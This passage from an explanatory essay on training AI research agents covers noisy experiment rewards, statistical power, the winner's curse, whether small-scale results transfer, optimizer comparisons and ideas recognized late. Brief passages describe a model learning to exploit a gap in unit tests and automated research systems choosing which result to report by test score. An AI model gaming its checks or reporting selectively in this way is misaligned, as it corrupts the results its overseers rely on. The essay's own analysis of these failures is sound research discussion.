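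The reward was also graded, and most of it came from producing a valid submission and passing the thresholds for the median and each medal. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded only the format and a gold medal, the medal rate of their largest model fell by half.

The agents were tested on 22 real contests not used in training. The number of contests in which they won a medal rose from 3 to 5 for the smallest of the three models, from 4 to 5 for the middle one and from 3 to 6 for the largest. These gains are large in relative terms, but each amounts to one to three contests. On a second benchmark of 62 contests, the gain in average ranking against human contestants ranged from 0.1 to 9.4 points out of 100, depending on the model and the program that ran it as an agent.

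A small synthetic task with 150 examples also gives an agent no practice in loading data that won't fit in memory, and methods that need a lot of data will rarely perform best on it. The hidden rules in such tasks are probably tidier than the patterns in real data.

### From short experiments to long ones

A more serious worry is that agents trained on short experiments won't learn to manage long ones. Someone who starts a two-day run has to decide whether to try a short pilot first, what to measure along the way, when to give up, and what to do in the meantime. If a program takes 14 seconds, the agent can run it again, so training rewards very little of this kind of planning.

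Zhou and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging, because their agents trained with a limit of 90 seconds per program and still won more medals when the limit was four hours. But the programs may not have run for hours, since the average program on the contests Zhou and colleagues started from took about three minutes. They also varied the number of turns. One agent, trained on up to 20 turns, kept improving up to 30 and then got worse. Its history no longer fitted into the amount of text the model could read at once, and after losing parts of it the agent often got stuck in loops.

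Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark is stronger evidence, since the best model tested beat human experts at using a 40-hour budget. They suggest that AI companies may not be training for experimental taste directly, and that it may be improving as a by-product of general progress. If so, models have learned a good deal about long projects without much direct practice. Newer models also make better use of the later hours: 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved after the 30-hour mark, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. Still, each attempt consisted of many shorter experiments, and scoring a result usually took under ten minutes.

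Some of the models' remaining weaknesses are in managing runs. Fable 5.1 often put several training runs into one experiment, and it rarely stopped an experiment early except to fix a bug. The human experts typically changed one thing at a time. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think more while its experiments ran, it often predicted the results in advance and wrote down conditions for stopping a run. It then needed 1.38 times less computing to reach the same score, though the 95% interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no improvement. Models may therefore already have some of these skills but not use them by default.

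Shrinking a task also works only if the research question doesn't depend on size. Classifying road damage is a reasonable exercise with 147 images. But a researcher can't use a small model to learn whether a training method helps a very large one unless the result carries over.

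## Noisy results and small experiments that mislead

An experiment can give the wrong answer because of variance or bias. Variance means that the same training run gives a slightly different score each time, and averaging enough repeats makes it negligible. Bias is an error that all the repeats share, so averaging doesn't remove it. For example, sorting documents from easy to hard might help a small model but hurt a large one. A researcher who tested only the small model could wrongly conclude that sorting helps the large one too, and more runs of the small model would make them more confident in that conclusion.

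### Where the scatter comes from

Training programs usually start from a random seed, a number that determines the model's initial parameters and the order in which it sees the data, so a different seed produces a different model. Evaluation adds more variation, because a benchmark is a sample of possible questions and models often draw their answers partly at random. On a 30-question AIME competition, one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that the scores of nine models on mathematics benchmarks had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 evaluation seeds.

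Researchers have known for years that small experiments can mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot that differed only in their random seed. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, a statistical test found a highly significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016), although there was no real difference.

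Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, separately measured the sources of variation in results on five tasks, from classifying images to predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They varied each source in the training procedure 200 times. The largest source was the choice of examples for the training and test sets. The initial parameters generally contributed less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the data. The search for good hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training, contributed about as much as the initial parameters. The total variation was similar to typical published improvements.

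Bouthillier and colleagues simulated a common shortcut, in which a researcher runs each method once and declares a winner if the gap between their scores is as large as a typical published one. The shortcut produced false wins about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements.

Pretraining language models is less erratic. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes, concludes that it is largely stable, with some exceptions. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters from three seeds. Its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.21 percentage points across the seeds. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports averages between 55.5% and 55.7% for three runs of a slightly larger model, but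 those runs shared the first 90% of their training, so they probably understate how much fully separate runs would vary.

Scores on a single benchmark are noisier than averages across benchmarks. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) found standard deviations of up to 2 points on most tasks for some training sets. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, can be noisier still. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that scores varied between training runs by about twice the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of benchmark questions. The researchers had been reporting differences smaller than this variation between runs.

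### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one method beats another. The number of runs she needs of each is

n = 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ ÷ δ)²,

where δ is the true difference between the methods and σ is the standard deviation between runs. The value of z₁ depends on how often she will tolerate a false alarm, and is 1.96 for the usual 5% level. The value of z₂ depends on how often she wants to catch a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80% of the time. If the difference is as large as the spread, n = 2 × 2.80² ≈ 15.7, so she needs 16 runs of each method. If it is half as large, she needs 63, and if it is a quarter as large, 252.

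*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recommends calculations of this kind for reinforcement learning, where researchers had often averaged fewer than five runs. The calculations also matter for less noisy experiments. Given the variation between runs that Zhao and colleagues measured, detecting a gain of 0.2 points would take about 17 runs of each version, and detecting a gain of 0.1 points would take about 68. Each of their runs took 16 hours on eight chips, and they tested most designs only once.

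Pairing runs can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. The researcher trains both versions from the same seed and looks only at the difference, so any luck the two share cancels out. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the ordinary model scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 from three seeds, while the gain from the new method was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7. On a grammar benchmark, though, the gain still ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single pair could have shown the wrong sign.

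Repeats stop helping if they all share the same bad luck. A researcher often tunes the hyperparameters once and then repeats the run with new seeds. If the tuning happened to go badly for one method, every repeat inherits the mistake. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of the average of k such repeats as

σ² ÷ k + ρ × σ² × (k − 1) ÷ k,

where ρ is the correlation between repeats. The first term shrinks towards zero as k grows, but the second grows towards ρσ². If ρ is 0.1, even a million repeats are only as good as ten independent ones. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, repeats that varied only the initial parameters were never worth more than about two fully independent repeats. Varying everything except the tuning did much better on most tasks, and took 21 hours for 100 repeats instead of 1,070.

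### The winner's curse

Noise misleads researchers more when they try many ideas. If a researcher tests 20 ideas that have no effect, once each, the best one will on average appear to improve results by about 1.9 standard deviations of the noise, and with 100 such ideas this rises to 2.5. The idea with the highest score tends to be one that was lucky, an effect called the winner's curse.

Real ideas usually differ in quality, and then part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula. Leaving aside errors that all the candidates share, the best one's measured gain exceeds its true gain by

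(1 − h²) × σ × κ

on average. Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is 1.87 for 20 candidates. If half of the variance is real, the winner looks about 0.9 standard deviations better than it is.

The winner's curse also affects an agent that tests one change at a time and keeps whatever seems to help. Suppose a change makes the model worse by one standard deviation of the noise. It has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement, and when it does, the average apparent gain is half a standard deviation. An agent that builds on each accepted change can accumulate harmful changes while its recorded score goes up.

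*AIRA_2* (2026) describes how a lucky split of the data can let an inferior program survive when research agents search for good programs on Kaggle-style contests. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that some automated research systems choose which experiment to report by its test score, even when another has better training and validation scores.

Choosing models by test score may inflate accuracy less than theory suggests. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compares choosing by test score with choosing by validation score in an automatic model search on 58 datasets. Choosing by test score inflated the reported accuracy by 0.11 points with two candidates and 0.27 points with 80. The theoretical bound for 80 candidates was 1.30 points, but the measured inflation was lower partly because the comparison was with a model that was already well chosen.

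The simple remedy is to run the winner again with new seeds and count only the new results, which its earlier luck can't affect. This requires extra runs and doesn't help with bias.

### Noisy rewards

When an agent learns from noisy experiments, its rewards are noisy too. If the noise is unrelated to the agent's choices, it averages out over many rollouts, so the average gradient still points in the right direction, but training needs more rollouts to estimate it.

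DeepSeek's method of calculating advantages can also amplify noise. A group with identical rewards produces no gradient, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes, but noisy numerical scores almost never tie exactly. Four equally good programs might score 0.502, 0.500, 0.499 and 0.499. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The luckiest program is then reinforced almost as strongly as the one correct answer out of four in the earlier example, which had an advantage of +1.73.

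For pass-or-fail rewards, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reduces the effect of errors to a single number:

J = (share of good attempts accepted) − (share of bad attempts accepted).

J is the share of good ideas an experiment accepts minus the share of bad ideas it accepts. If J is above zero, training moves the model towards good attempts. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is below zero, the model learns to do the wrong thing. An experiment that accepts 60% of good ideas and 40% of bad ones is a poor guide, but its J is 0.2, so an agent could in principle learn from it.

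However, J can change during training. In the earlier example of unit tests with a gap, J starts at about 0.99 and falls to zero once the model exploits the gap every time. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to exploit systematic errors such as this gap.

### Whether small experiments pick the right winner

Small experiments also have systematic errors. Scale transfer is the degree to which a small experiment's result holds in a larger one. One way to measure it is to rank the same options at both sizes and calculate the percentage of pairs that come out in the same order, which Magnusson and colleagues call decision accuracy. Random guessing would score about 50%.

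*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) is a well-known warning that published improvements may not carry over to other settings. It retested dozens of published changes to the Transformer, the standard design for language models, in one codebase and at a single model size of about 223 million parameters. Most of the changes didn't help, and the ones that did were mostly small tweaks, changes that added parameters or slowed the model down, or ideas that came from the same codebase.

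Noise doesn't explain this, since the original model's loss had a standard deviation of only 0.005 over five runs and many of the changes raised the loss by ten times that. Mistakes in the code also seem unlikely. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 changes to check it, and all six who replied said it was correct. Narang and colleagues kept the hyperparameters fixed, which may have put some changes at a disadvantage. When they tried 25 configurations of one poor performer, its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the original Transformer's 2.182.

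Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and then varied the model size. With 19 tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false win is about 62%, so they required much stronger evidence for each change. Only two changes passed at 1.2 billion parameters. At 3 billion, one of them crashed early in training with all three seeds.

The changes that didn't crash transferred better. Zhao and colleagues trained seven promising ones at 3 billion parameters, and all seven still beat the baseline, but their order changed. The best change at 1.2 billion ranked sixth at 3 billion, and the best at 3 billion had ranked seventh at 1.2 billion. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.27, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with seven changes and one run of each. The baseline at 3 billion was also a single run, so an unusually bad result there would have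 inflated all seven gains, although even the smallest gain was more than four times the spread measured at 1.2 billion.

An experiment's metric can mislead, as can its size. One change to the attention mechanism raised validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered average benchmark accuracy by 16 points. A researcher who looked only at the loss would have thought the change nearly harmless. Zhao and colleagues found mismatches this large only for changes to attention, so loss may be a fair guide to other changes.

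The best measurements of whether small-scale results hold at larger scale concern the choice of training data. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 text collections, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three seeds. They ranked the collections by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The 150-million-parameter models used about 2% as much compute each as the 1-billion-parameter models. The two sizes agreed on the order of about 80% of the 300 pairs of collections, so the smaller models got about 60 pairs wrong.

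A verifier based on such experiments would accept 80% of the right choices and 20% of the wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.6. So training an agent on the results of small models should, on balance, teach it to choose data that works for larger ones. But some collections of data may reliably look better at small scale than at large scale, and an agent could learn to favour those. The largest models here are also tiny by the standards of AI companies, and small and large models may agree less often when the difference in size is greater.

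Some of the 20% of wrong decisions come from noise, which is easier to fix than bias. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that benchmarks with a wide spread between models and little random variation gave much better decisions on the same set of models. The ratio of spread to random variation had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues also got better predictions by replacing right-or-wrong scoring with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This raised decision accuracy from an almost useless level to about 80% on two coding benchmarks that were too hard for the small models, but it didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks.

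Poorly chosen hyperparameters can also make small and large models rank datasets differently. According to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), small changes in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, can reverse a small model's ranking of datasets. When small and large models both used a very low learning rate, their rankings mostly agreed.

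### Optimizers and hyperparameter transfer

Hyperparameters are central to a dispute about optimizers, the algorithms that use gradients to update a model's parameters. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, often claiming that these reach the same loss up to twice as fast.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer by changing one hyperparameter at a time and keeping the changes that helped. Much of the alternatives' claimed advantage disappeared, because earlier comparisons had used poorly tuned AdamW baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe made it twice as fast. The best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW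 on the smallest models and only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon, one of the leading alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Stopping the runs early could also have given the wrong ranking, because optimizers sometimes changed places late in training as the learning rate fell. The ranking depended on the amount of data too. Muon won with less data but lost to other optimizers with more.

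Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the shrinking gains come from badly chosen hyperparameters for the larger models. Tuning a very large model by trial and error takes too much compute, so researchers tune a small one and carry the settings over. The maximal update parameterization, or μP, is a set of rules for doing this.

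The idea is to make each training step change a layer's output by about the same amount at any model width. With AdamW, a step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η. A neuron multiplies its d inputs by their weights and adds up the results, so its output shifts by the sum of d small changes. These changes tend to have the same sign, so the total shift is proportional to η × d. To keep it constant, η has to be proportional to 1/d, which means halving the learning rate when the width doubles. The rule differs for other optimizers. Muon's learning rate in the main layers, for example, should stay the same as the model widens.

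Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimizer at 190 million parameters and used μP to set the learning rates for larger models. They also reduced weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, in proportion to width. Muon's speedup over AdamW stayed near 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they instead scaled Muon's settings by the rule that suits AdamW, the speedup fell below 1.1 times at the largest size, much like the decline Wen and colleagues had seen. Doubling or halving the settings chosen by the better rule didn't improve any optimizer.

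Small tuning errors have such large effects because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in the compute needed to reach it. By the same arithmetic, the drop in loss from 3.26 to 3.24 in the earlier example of sorted documents would correspond to a difference of about 12% in compute.

This probably explains much of the disagreement about optimizers, but it may not explain all of it. Wen and colleagues adjusted their settings for size, using formulas fitted to smaller runs. They checked the formula for AdamW with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters and found it accurate. If the formula for Muon was less accurate, their comparison would have understated Muon's advantage. The two studies also used different batch sizes, and *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that the best optimizer can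 change with batch size, model size and training length. Developers have since used Muon to train models with a trillion parameters, so it works at that scale, but those runs don't show how much faster it is than AdamW.

μP has limits of its own. Its mathematics describes infinitely wide models trained for a fixed number of steps. At realistic widths, Qiu and colleagues found that the best learning rate still drifted for several optimizers, and for one of them, SOAP, the predicted behaviour failed even at the start of training. They could fix both problems by applying the optimizer to fixed-size blocks of each layer. μP's own rule for weight decay was also wrong in practice, which is why they replaced it. They advise caution when the width grows by more than a factor of ten, because a larger study with Adam found that μP could set the learning rate considerably too high. And even perfect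 settings only make the comparison at each size fair. They don't guarantee that an idea that helps a small model will help a big one.

### Extrapolating from several sizes

Researchers can try to predict the large result by running an experiment at several small sizes and following the trend. They usually fit a scaling law such as

L(C) = A ÷ C^α + E,

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. A and α describe how high the curve starts and how fast it falls. To predict accuracy on a benchmark, Magnusson and colleagues fit a second, S-shaped curve that converts loss into accuracy.

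Measuring how loss changes with compute across several small experiments can reveal a crossover that a single small experiment would miss. Suppose method X has a loss of 1 ÷ C^0.10 + 2 and method Y has a loss of 1.05 ÷ C^0.15 + 2, where C is the amount of compute. With one unit of compute, X is better, at 3.00 against 3.05. With 100 units, Y is better, at 2.53 against 2.63. Someone who had measured both slopes accurately at small sizes could have predicted this.

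Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of extrapolation, and none led to better decisions for the same amount of computing than ranking the datasets at one small size. A scaling law needs several runs for each option, and a small error in the slope causes a larger error in the prediction the further the line is extended. Real crossovers are also hard to tell from noise. Smooth curves can't be expected to predict sudden failures either. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the change that crashed at 3 billion parameters had looked like one of the two best at 1.2 billion.

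The best-known case of small experiments misleading researchers is a 2020 scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues. It implied that developers with more computing power should use most of it for bigger models and relatively little for more data. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" law showed that they should increase model size and data in equal proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) recounts how later studies traced the error partly to the small models behind the first law. The two recipes are almost equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested, and the difference appears only with more computing power.

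Gundlach and colleagues asked how much of the field's past progress depended on scale. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small Transformer, they found that most had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two each. These gains seemed about the same at every size tested, so small experiments are a reasonable way to find improvements of this kind.

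The Transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew as the loss target got harder. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extending these trends to 2023 computing budgets, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the correction of Kaplan's scaling law made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. This is a very long extrapolation, since none of the models they trained for it had more than 29 million parameters.

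If this analysis is roughly right, small experiments would have shown that the Transformer was an improvement but greatly understated how large an improvement it was. The Chinchilla correction would have been harder to find, because an agent rewarded only for results at sizes where the old and corrected recipes perform alike would have had no reason to prefer the corrected one.

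## Important ideas recognized years late

Sometimes an idea's value can't be tested for years because the idea needs faster computers, more data or other inventions. If a developer waited to reward a research agent until its idea succeeded, the delay would slow training and make the reward much less informative.

### Why a late reward teaches little

By the time the reward arrives, the agent has made thousands of other decisions, and training has to divide the credit among them. Many reinforcement learning methods use a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, so that a reward r that comes k decisions later counts as

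γᵏ × r.

If γ is 0.99, the reward keeps 90% of its value after 10 decisions, 37% after 100 and 0.004% after 1,000. A success that far away would have almost no effect on training.

Setting γ to 1 keeps the whole reward, but each decision also gets credit or blame for everything else that happened. Suppose a research programme involves 1,000 decisions, and in each the agent picks at random between a good option, which adds one point to the final score, and a bad option, which adds nothing. The final score has a standard deviation of about 16 points, so a programme that scores one standard deviation above average has made about 516 good decisions and 484 bad ones, and training reinforces them all.

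The formula for comparing two methods also gives the amount of data needed to judge a single decision. To detect a one-point effect against 16 points of noise, the agent would need about 3,900 programmes with the good option and 3,900 with the bad one. If each programme had only 10 decisions, 35 with each option would be enough. The number of programmes needed grows in proportion to the number of decisions in each.

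DeepSeek's training faced the same problem, but it could average over millions of attempts. An agent could also learn about all 1,000 decisions at once from the same 7,800 programmes, if those decisions came up in every programme. Real research programmes are too few and too varied for this.

### Backpropagation

Backpropagation, which is used to train almost all neural networks today, is a well-documented example of late recognition. It works backwards from the network's output to calculate, in a single pass, how a small change to each parameter would affect the network's error.

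According to *Who invented backpropagation?*, Seppo Linnainmaa described backpropagation in a 1970 master's thesis but did not apply it to neural networks. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, developed it independently around 1971 as a way to train networks with several layers. In his later account, quoted in *backstory of backpropagation*, his thesis committee first doubted that the method would work, then told him it would work but was too simple for a Harvard doctorate. Werbos also recalled that Marvin Minsky, one of the most prominent AI researchers of the time, refused to get involved. The method needed artificial neurons with smoothly varying outputs, and Minsky said everybody knew that real neurons either fire or don't.

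Werbos finally got his doctorate in 1974 by using backpropagation to fit a forecasting model of nationalism, after the standard technique proved too slow. He didn't manage to publish the method properly until about 1982.

In the early 1980s, David Rumelhart reinvented backpropagation and described it to Geoffrey Hinton, who explained why he thought it wouldn't work. Hinton preferred a rival method, the Boltzmann machine, and spent more than a year trying to improve it. When he reconsidered backpropagation, none of his group's ten students would write the program, so he wrote it himself in a weekend. He first tested it on a network that had to pass eight patterns through three hidden units. The weights didn't have the structure he expected, so he concluded that backpropagation wasn't that good, until he saw that the network's error was zero. He, Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the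 method in 1986, and this time other researchers adopted it.

For at least part of those fifteen years, researchers could have tested backpropagation quickly and with fairly modest resources. Terrence Sejnowski tried it soon after Rumelhart showed it to him in 1983 and found it about ten times faster than Boltzmann machines. Expert judgement caused much of the delay, and an agent that had run the experiment would have done better than Minsky or Hinton.

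Small tests could show only that backpropagation worked on small networks. In a 1991 interview, Marvin Minsky still dismissed it as a slow method that couldn't learn anything difficult. He was wrong, but nobody could have proved it with the computers of the time.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) attributes much of the remaining delay to the available chips. She uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

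Deep neural networks, which have many layers, lost this lottery for decades. By 1989 researchers had already combined backpropagation with convolutional networks, a design for recognizing images. Training these networks is mostly matrix multiplication, which consists of many simple calculations that can run at the same time. Ordinary processors were bad at this and spent much of their time moving data to and from memory. Graphics chips were much better at it, but companies had developed them for video games and animation, and researchers only began training neural networks on them in the 2000s. Hooker illustrates the difference with two papers on the same image-recognition task. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores, and a year later another team used two processor cores and four graphics chips.

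A fair test of deep networks in 1990 would have given them a low score, which would have been accurate for the computers of the time. Repeating the test or removing its loopholes wouldn't have helped, because the missing information was about future hardware. In a series of essays from the early 1980s, some researchers correctly argued that neural networks needed massively parallel computers. This showed good research taste, but no verifier could have rewarded it at the time.

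Software was also an obstacle, because LISP and Prolog, the main AI programming languages until the mid-1990s, suited systems built from logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write. AI that is good at coding should make this kind of obstacle much smaller, since it can write the software an unusual idea needs. It can't as easily supply a new chip, which Hooker says typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop.

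The hardware lottery is also hard to prove in any particular case. Capsule networks are an image-recognition design meant to handle rotation and spatial arrangement better than convolutional networks. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialized chips that most researchers use. They may be a good idea on the wrong hardware or a mediocre idea. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so people could blame hardware for the failure of almost any idea.

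### Ideas that got a hearing sooner

Other famous ideas in machine learning got a hearing much sooner. *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1996) presented the LSTM at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference then called NIPS. The paper showed that randomly guessing a network's weights solved several popular test problems faster than the methods those problems were meant to promote. It then used an LSTM to solve a harder problem that random guessing couldn't solve quickly.

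The LSTM's full influence took much longer to appear. Schmidhuber reports on Serious Science that by the end of the 2010s the main LSTM paper, published in 1997, was getting more citations a year than any other twentieth-century computer science paper. An agent rewarded for the conference acceptance would have received some credit for the idea, but far too little.

Dropout gained recognition within months. The technique switches off a random half of a network's hidden units on each training example, so that units can't rely too much on each other. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues) introduced it in July 2012. At NeurIPS that year, Hinton and Dahl gave an invited talk, *Dropout*, and reported new records in recognizing objects and predicting the activity of molecules.

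Word2vec, a method for representing words as lists of numbers, was accepted at a top conference in the same year it was introduced. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method in January 2013 and was presented as a workshop poster at the ICLR conference. NeurIPS accepted a second paper by Mikolov and colleagues in 2013, which one reviewer called good, clear and technically correct, and gave it a Test of Time award ten years later (NeurIPS, 2023). In a forum post, *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution*, CSPaper confuses the two papers and says that ICLR reviewers rejected the one that later won the award.

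### Measuring late recognition

Researchers who study citations use the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper that gets little attention for years and then suddenly becomes popular. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured this with what they call the beauty coefficient. Let c(t) be the number of citations a paper gets in year t after publication, and let m be the year in which it gets the most. Draw a straight line L(t) from the citations in year 0 to the peak in year m. The coefficient adds up how far the paper fell below this line each year:

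B = sum, for t from 0 to m, of (L(t) − c(t)) ÷ max(1, c(t)).

Dividing by c(t) reduces the score of papers that already had citations early on, and the 1 avoids division by zero. B is zero if citations rise steadily to the peak, and it increases with both the length of the wait and the height of the peak. A paper with no citations for ten years and then 10 in year 10 has a B of 45. B would be 450 if the peak were 100 citations, or 95 if the 10 citations had come in year 20.

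Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers and found that late recognition varies by degree, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify data, has a B of 3,978, one of the 15 highest scores. By their measure, it "woke" in 2002.

About 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. For instance, a 1977 anthropology paper about a small social network went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists began using its data as a benchmark. Even an excellent judge of anthropology research would have had little chance of predicting that use.

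How rare sleeping beauties are depends on the definition. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that B has no parameters, but users still have to choose the score above which a paper counts as a sleeping beauty. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) sets explicit limits on citations during and after the quiet period. By that definition, about one in a thousand papers with few or no citations in their first five years later becomes a sleeping beauty. A judge trained on such data could be right about 99.9% of the time by dismissing every neglected paper, but it would miss every sleeping beauty.

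Citations also don't directly measure usefulness. Statisticians used principal component analysis long before 2002, so the burst of citations to Pearson partly reflects a change in citing habits. Similarly, other researchers hardly cited Linnainmaa's thesis before the 2010s, although backpropagation had been in common use since the late 1980s.

The data also cover machine learning poorly. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) includes computer science but groups it with engineering. Ke and colleagues used journal papers published up to 2011, but much machine learning research appears at conferences, and most work on modern deep learning came later. Recent papers are also too new to show a long delay. Nobody can therefore tell from these studies what share of important machine learning ideas were recognized late.

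### How much of research this affects

Late recognition wouldn't matter much if most progress came from improvements whose value researchers could confirm quickly. Gated attention, a recent example, adds a simple gate that controls how much of the output of a Transformer's attention mechanism passes through. According to NStarX's *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), researchers compared dozens of versions on models of 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters, and one simple design consistently performed best. The paper received a best paper award, and the Qwen3-Next models already used the design. An agent could learn from experiments like these without waiting years, when they test changes to existing designs near the size at which researchers will use them.

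A major advance can prove itself quickly if the hardware for it already exists. Gundlach and colleagues found that two large changes account for most of the efficiency gains since 2012, and neither was delayed for long. The Transformer appeared in 2017 and replaced LSTMs in leading language models within a couple of years, and the Chinchilla correction came two years after the scaling law it corrected.

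The famous cases are also a bad guide to how common late recognition is, because they are chosen in hindsight. People retell the story of backpropagation because it eventually succeeded. Leaving out the many ideas from 1971 that deserved to be forgotten makes neglected ideas look better than they are. Good ideas that nobody has revived yet are missing too, so some of the real losses go uncounted.

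The Test of Time awards select in a different way, because only papers that NeurIPS accepted ten years earlier are eligible. NeurIPS (2024) chose the 2014 papers on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, and on sequence-to-sequence learning, a forerunner of today's language models. NeurIPS (2025) chose a 2015 paper on detecting objects in images. All three became very influential within a decade, but rejected papers and ideas that take 30 years to be recognized can't win. This selection problem applies to every kind of research, so we don't know how often recognition comes late and can't conclude that it is rare.

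A more practical answer is to retest old ideas whenever conditions change. Suppose an agent collects 1,000 abandoned ideas, one of which now works, and tests each with 16 runs of 25 minutes. On 100 machines this would take less than three days. If the good idea's effect is as large as the noise between runs, it has about an 80% chance of passing. About 25 useless ideas would also pass by chance. A second round with new seeds would leave about one of them, and the good idea would have a 64% chance of passing both rounds. The agent wouldn't need to predict which idea would become valuable, so it wouldn't have to be trained on rewards that arrive decades late.

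Routinely retesting old ideas could work well for those that are clearly written down and that a small experiment can test. Deep networks would probably have benefited from this as graphics chips improved. It wouldn't help with ideas that need chips nobody has built, or whose advantage appears only in very large models. It would also do little for research that has no agreed test, such as proposing a new explanation of how networks learn or choosing a safety problem that will matter for future systems.

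Human researchers are bad at recognizing such ideas too, so an agent could match the best of them without foreseeing what will matter in 20 years. However, researchers in a field disagree, so Werbos could keep working on backpropagation while Minsky dismissed it. A company that ran thousands of copies of one model might lose some of this disagreement, because the copies could all reject the same good idea for the same reason, much as Hinton's ten students did.

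## Training agents on the parts of research that can be scored

Developers can train agents on the parts of research that can already be scored, even though they can't reward an agent today for an idea that won't be shown to work until 2040. These parts are mainly four kinds of task.

| Task | What the score measures | Stages of research it exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a metric within a fixed budget | The final model's accuracy or loss | Designing experiments, implementing them and deciding what to try next |
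| Reproducing a published result | How well the new result and method match the paper | Implementation, plus design wherever the paper leaves something out |
| Debugging a training run | Whether the run finishes and the loss falls | Implementation, plus interpreting what went wrong |
| Writing faster code | Running time, provided the output is still correct | Implementation |

None of them exercises choosing a problem, because someone has to choose the problem before anyone can score an attempt at it.

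A single task often mixes these skills. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave agents ten hours on one chip to train a small model for a particular benchmark. In one attempt at a coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 started a run on about 203,000 examples, but it timed out after nearly six hours, 38% complete. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, found a missing configuration file, and eventually raised the model's score from 0% to 37.3%.

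### Training on single steps

Yang and colleagues' duration-aware training and Zhou and colleagues' miniature Kaggle tasks were two ways of making such practice feasible. In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) tried a third, training on one step at a time instead of whole rollouts. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on only nine machine learning tasks, involving images, text, tables and graphs.

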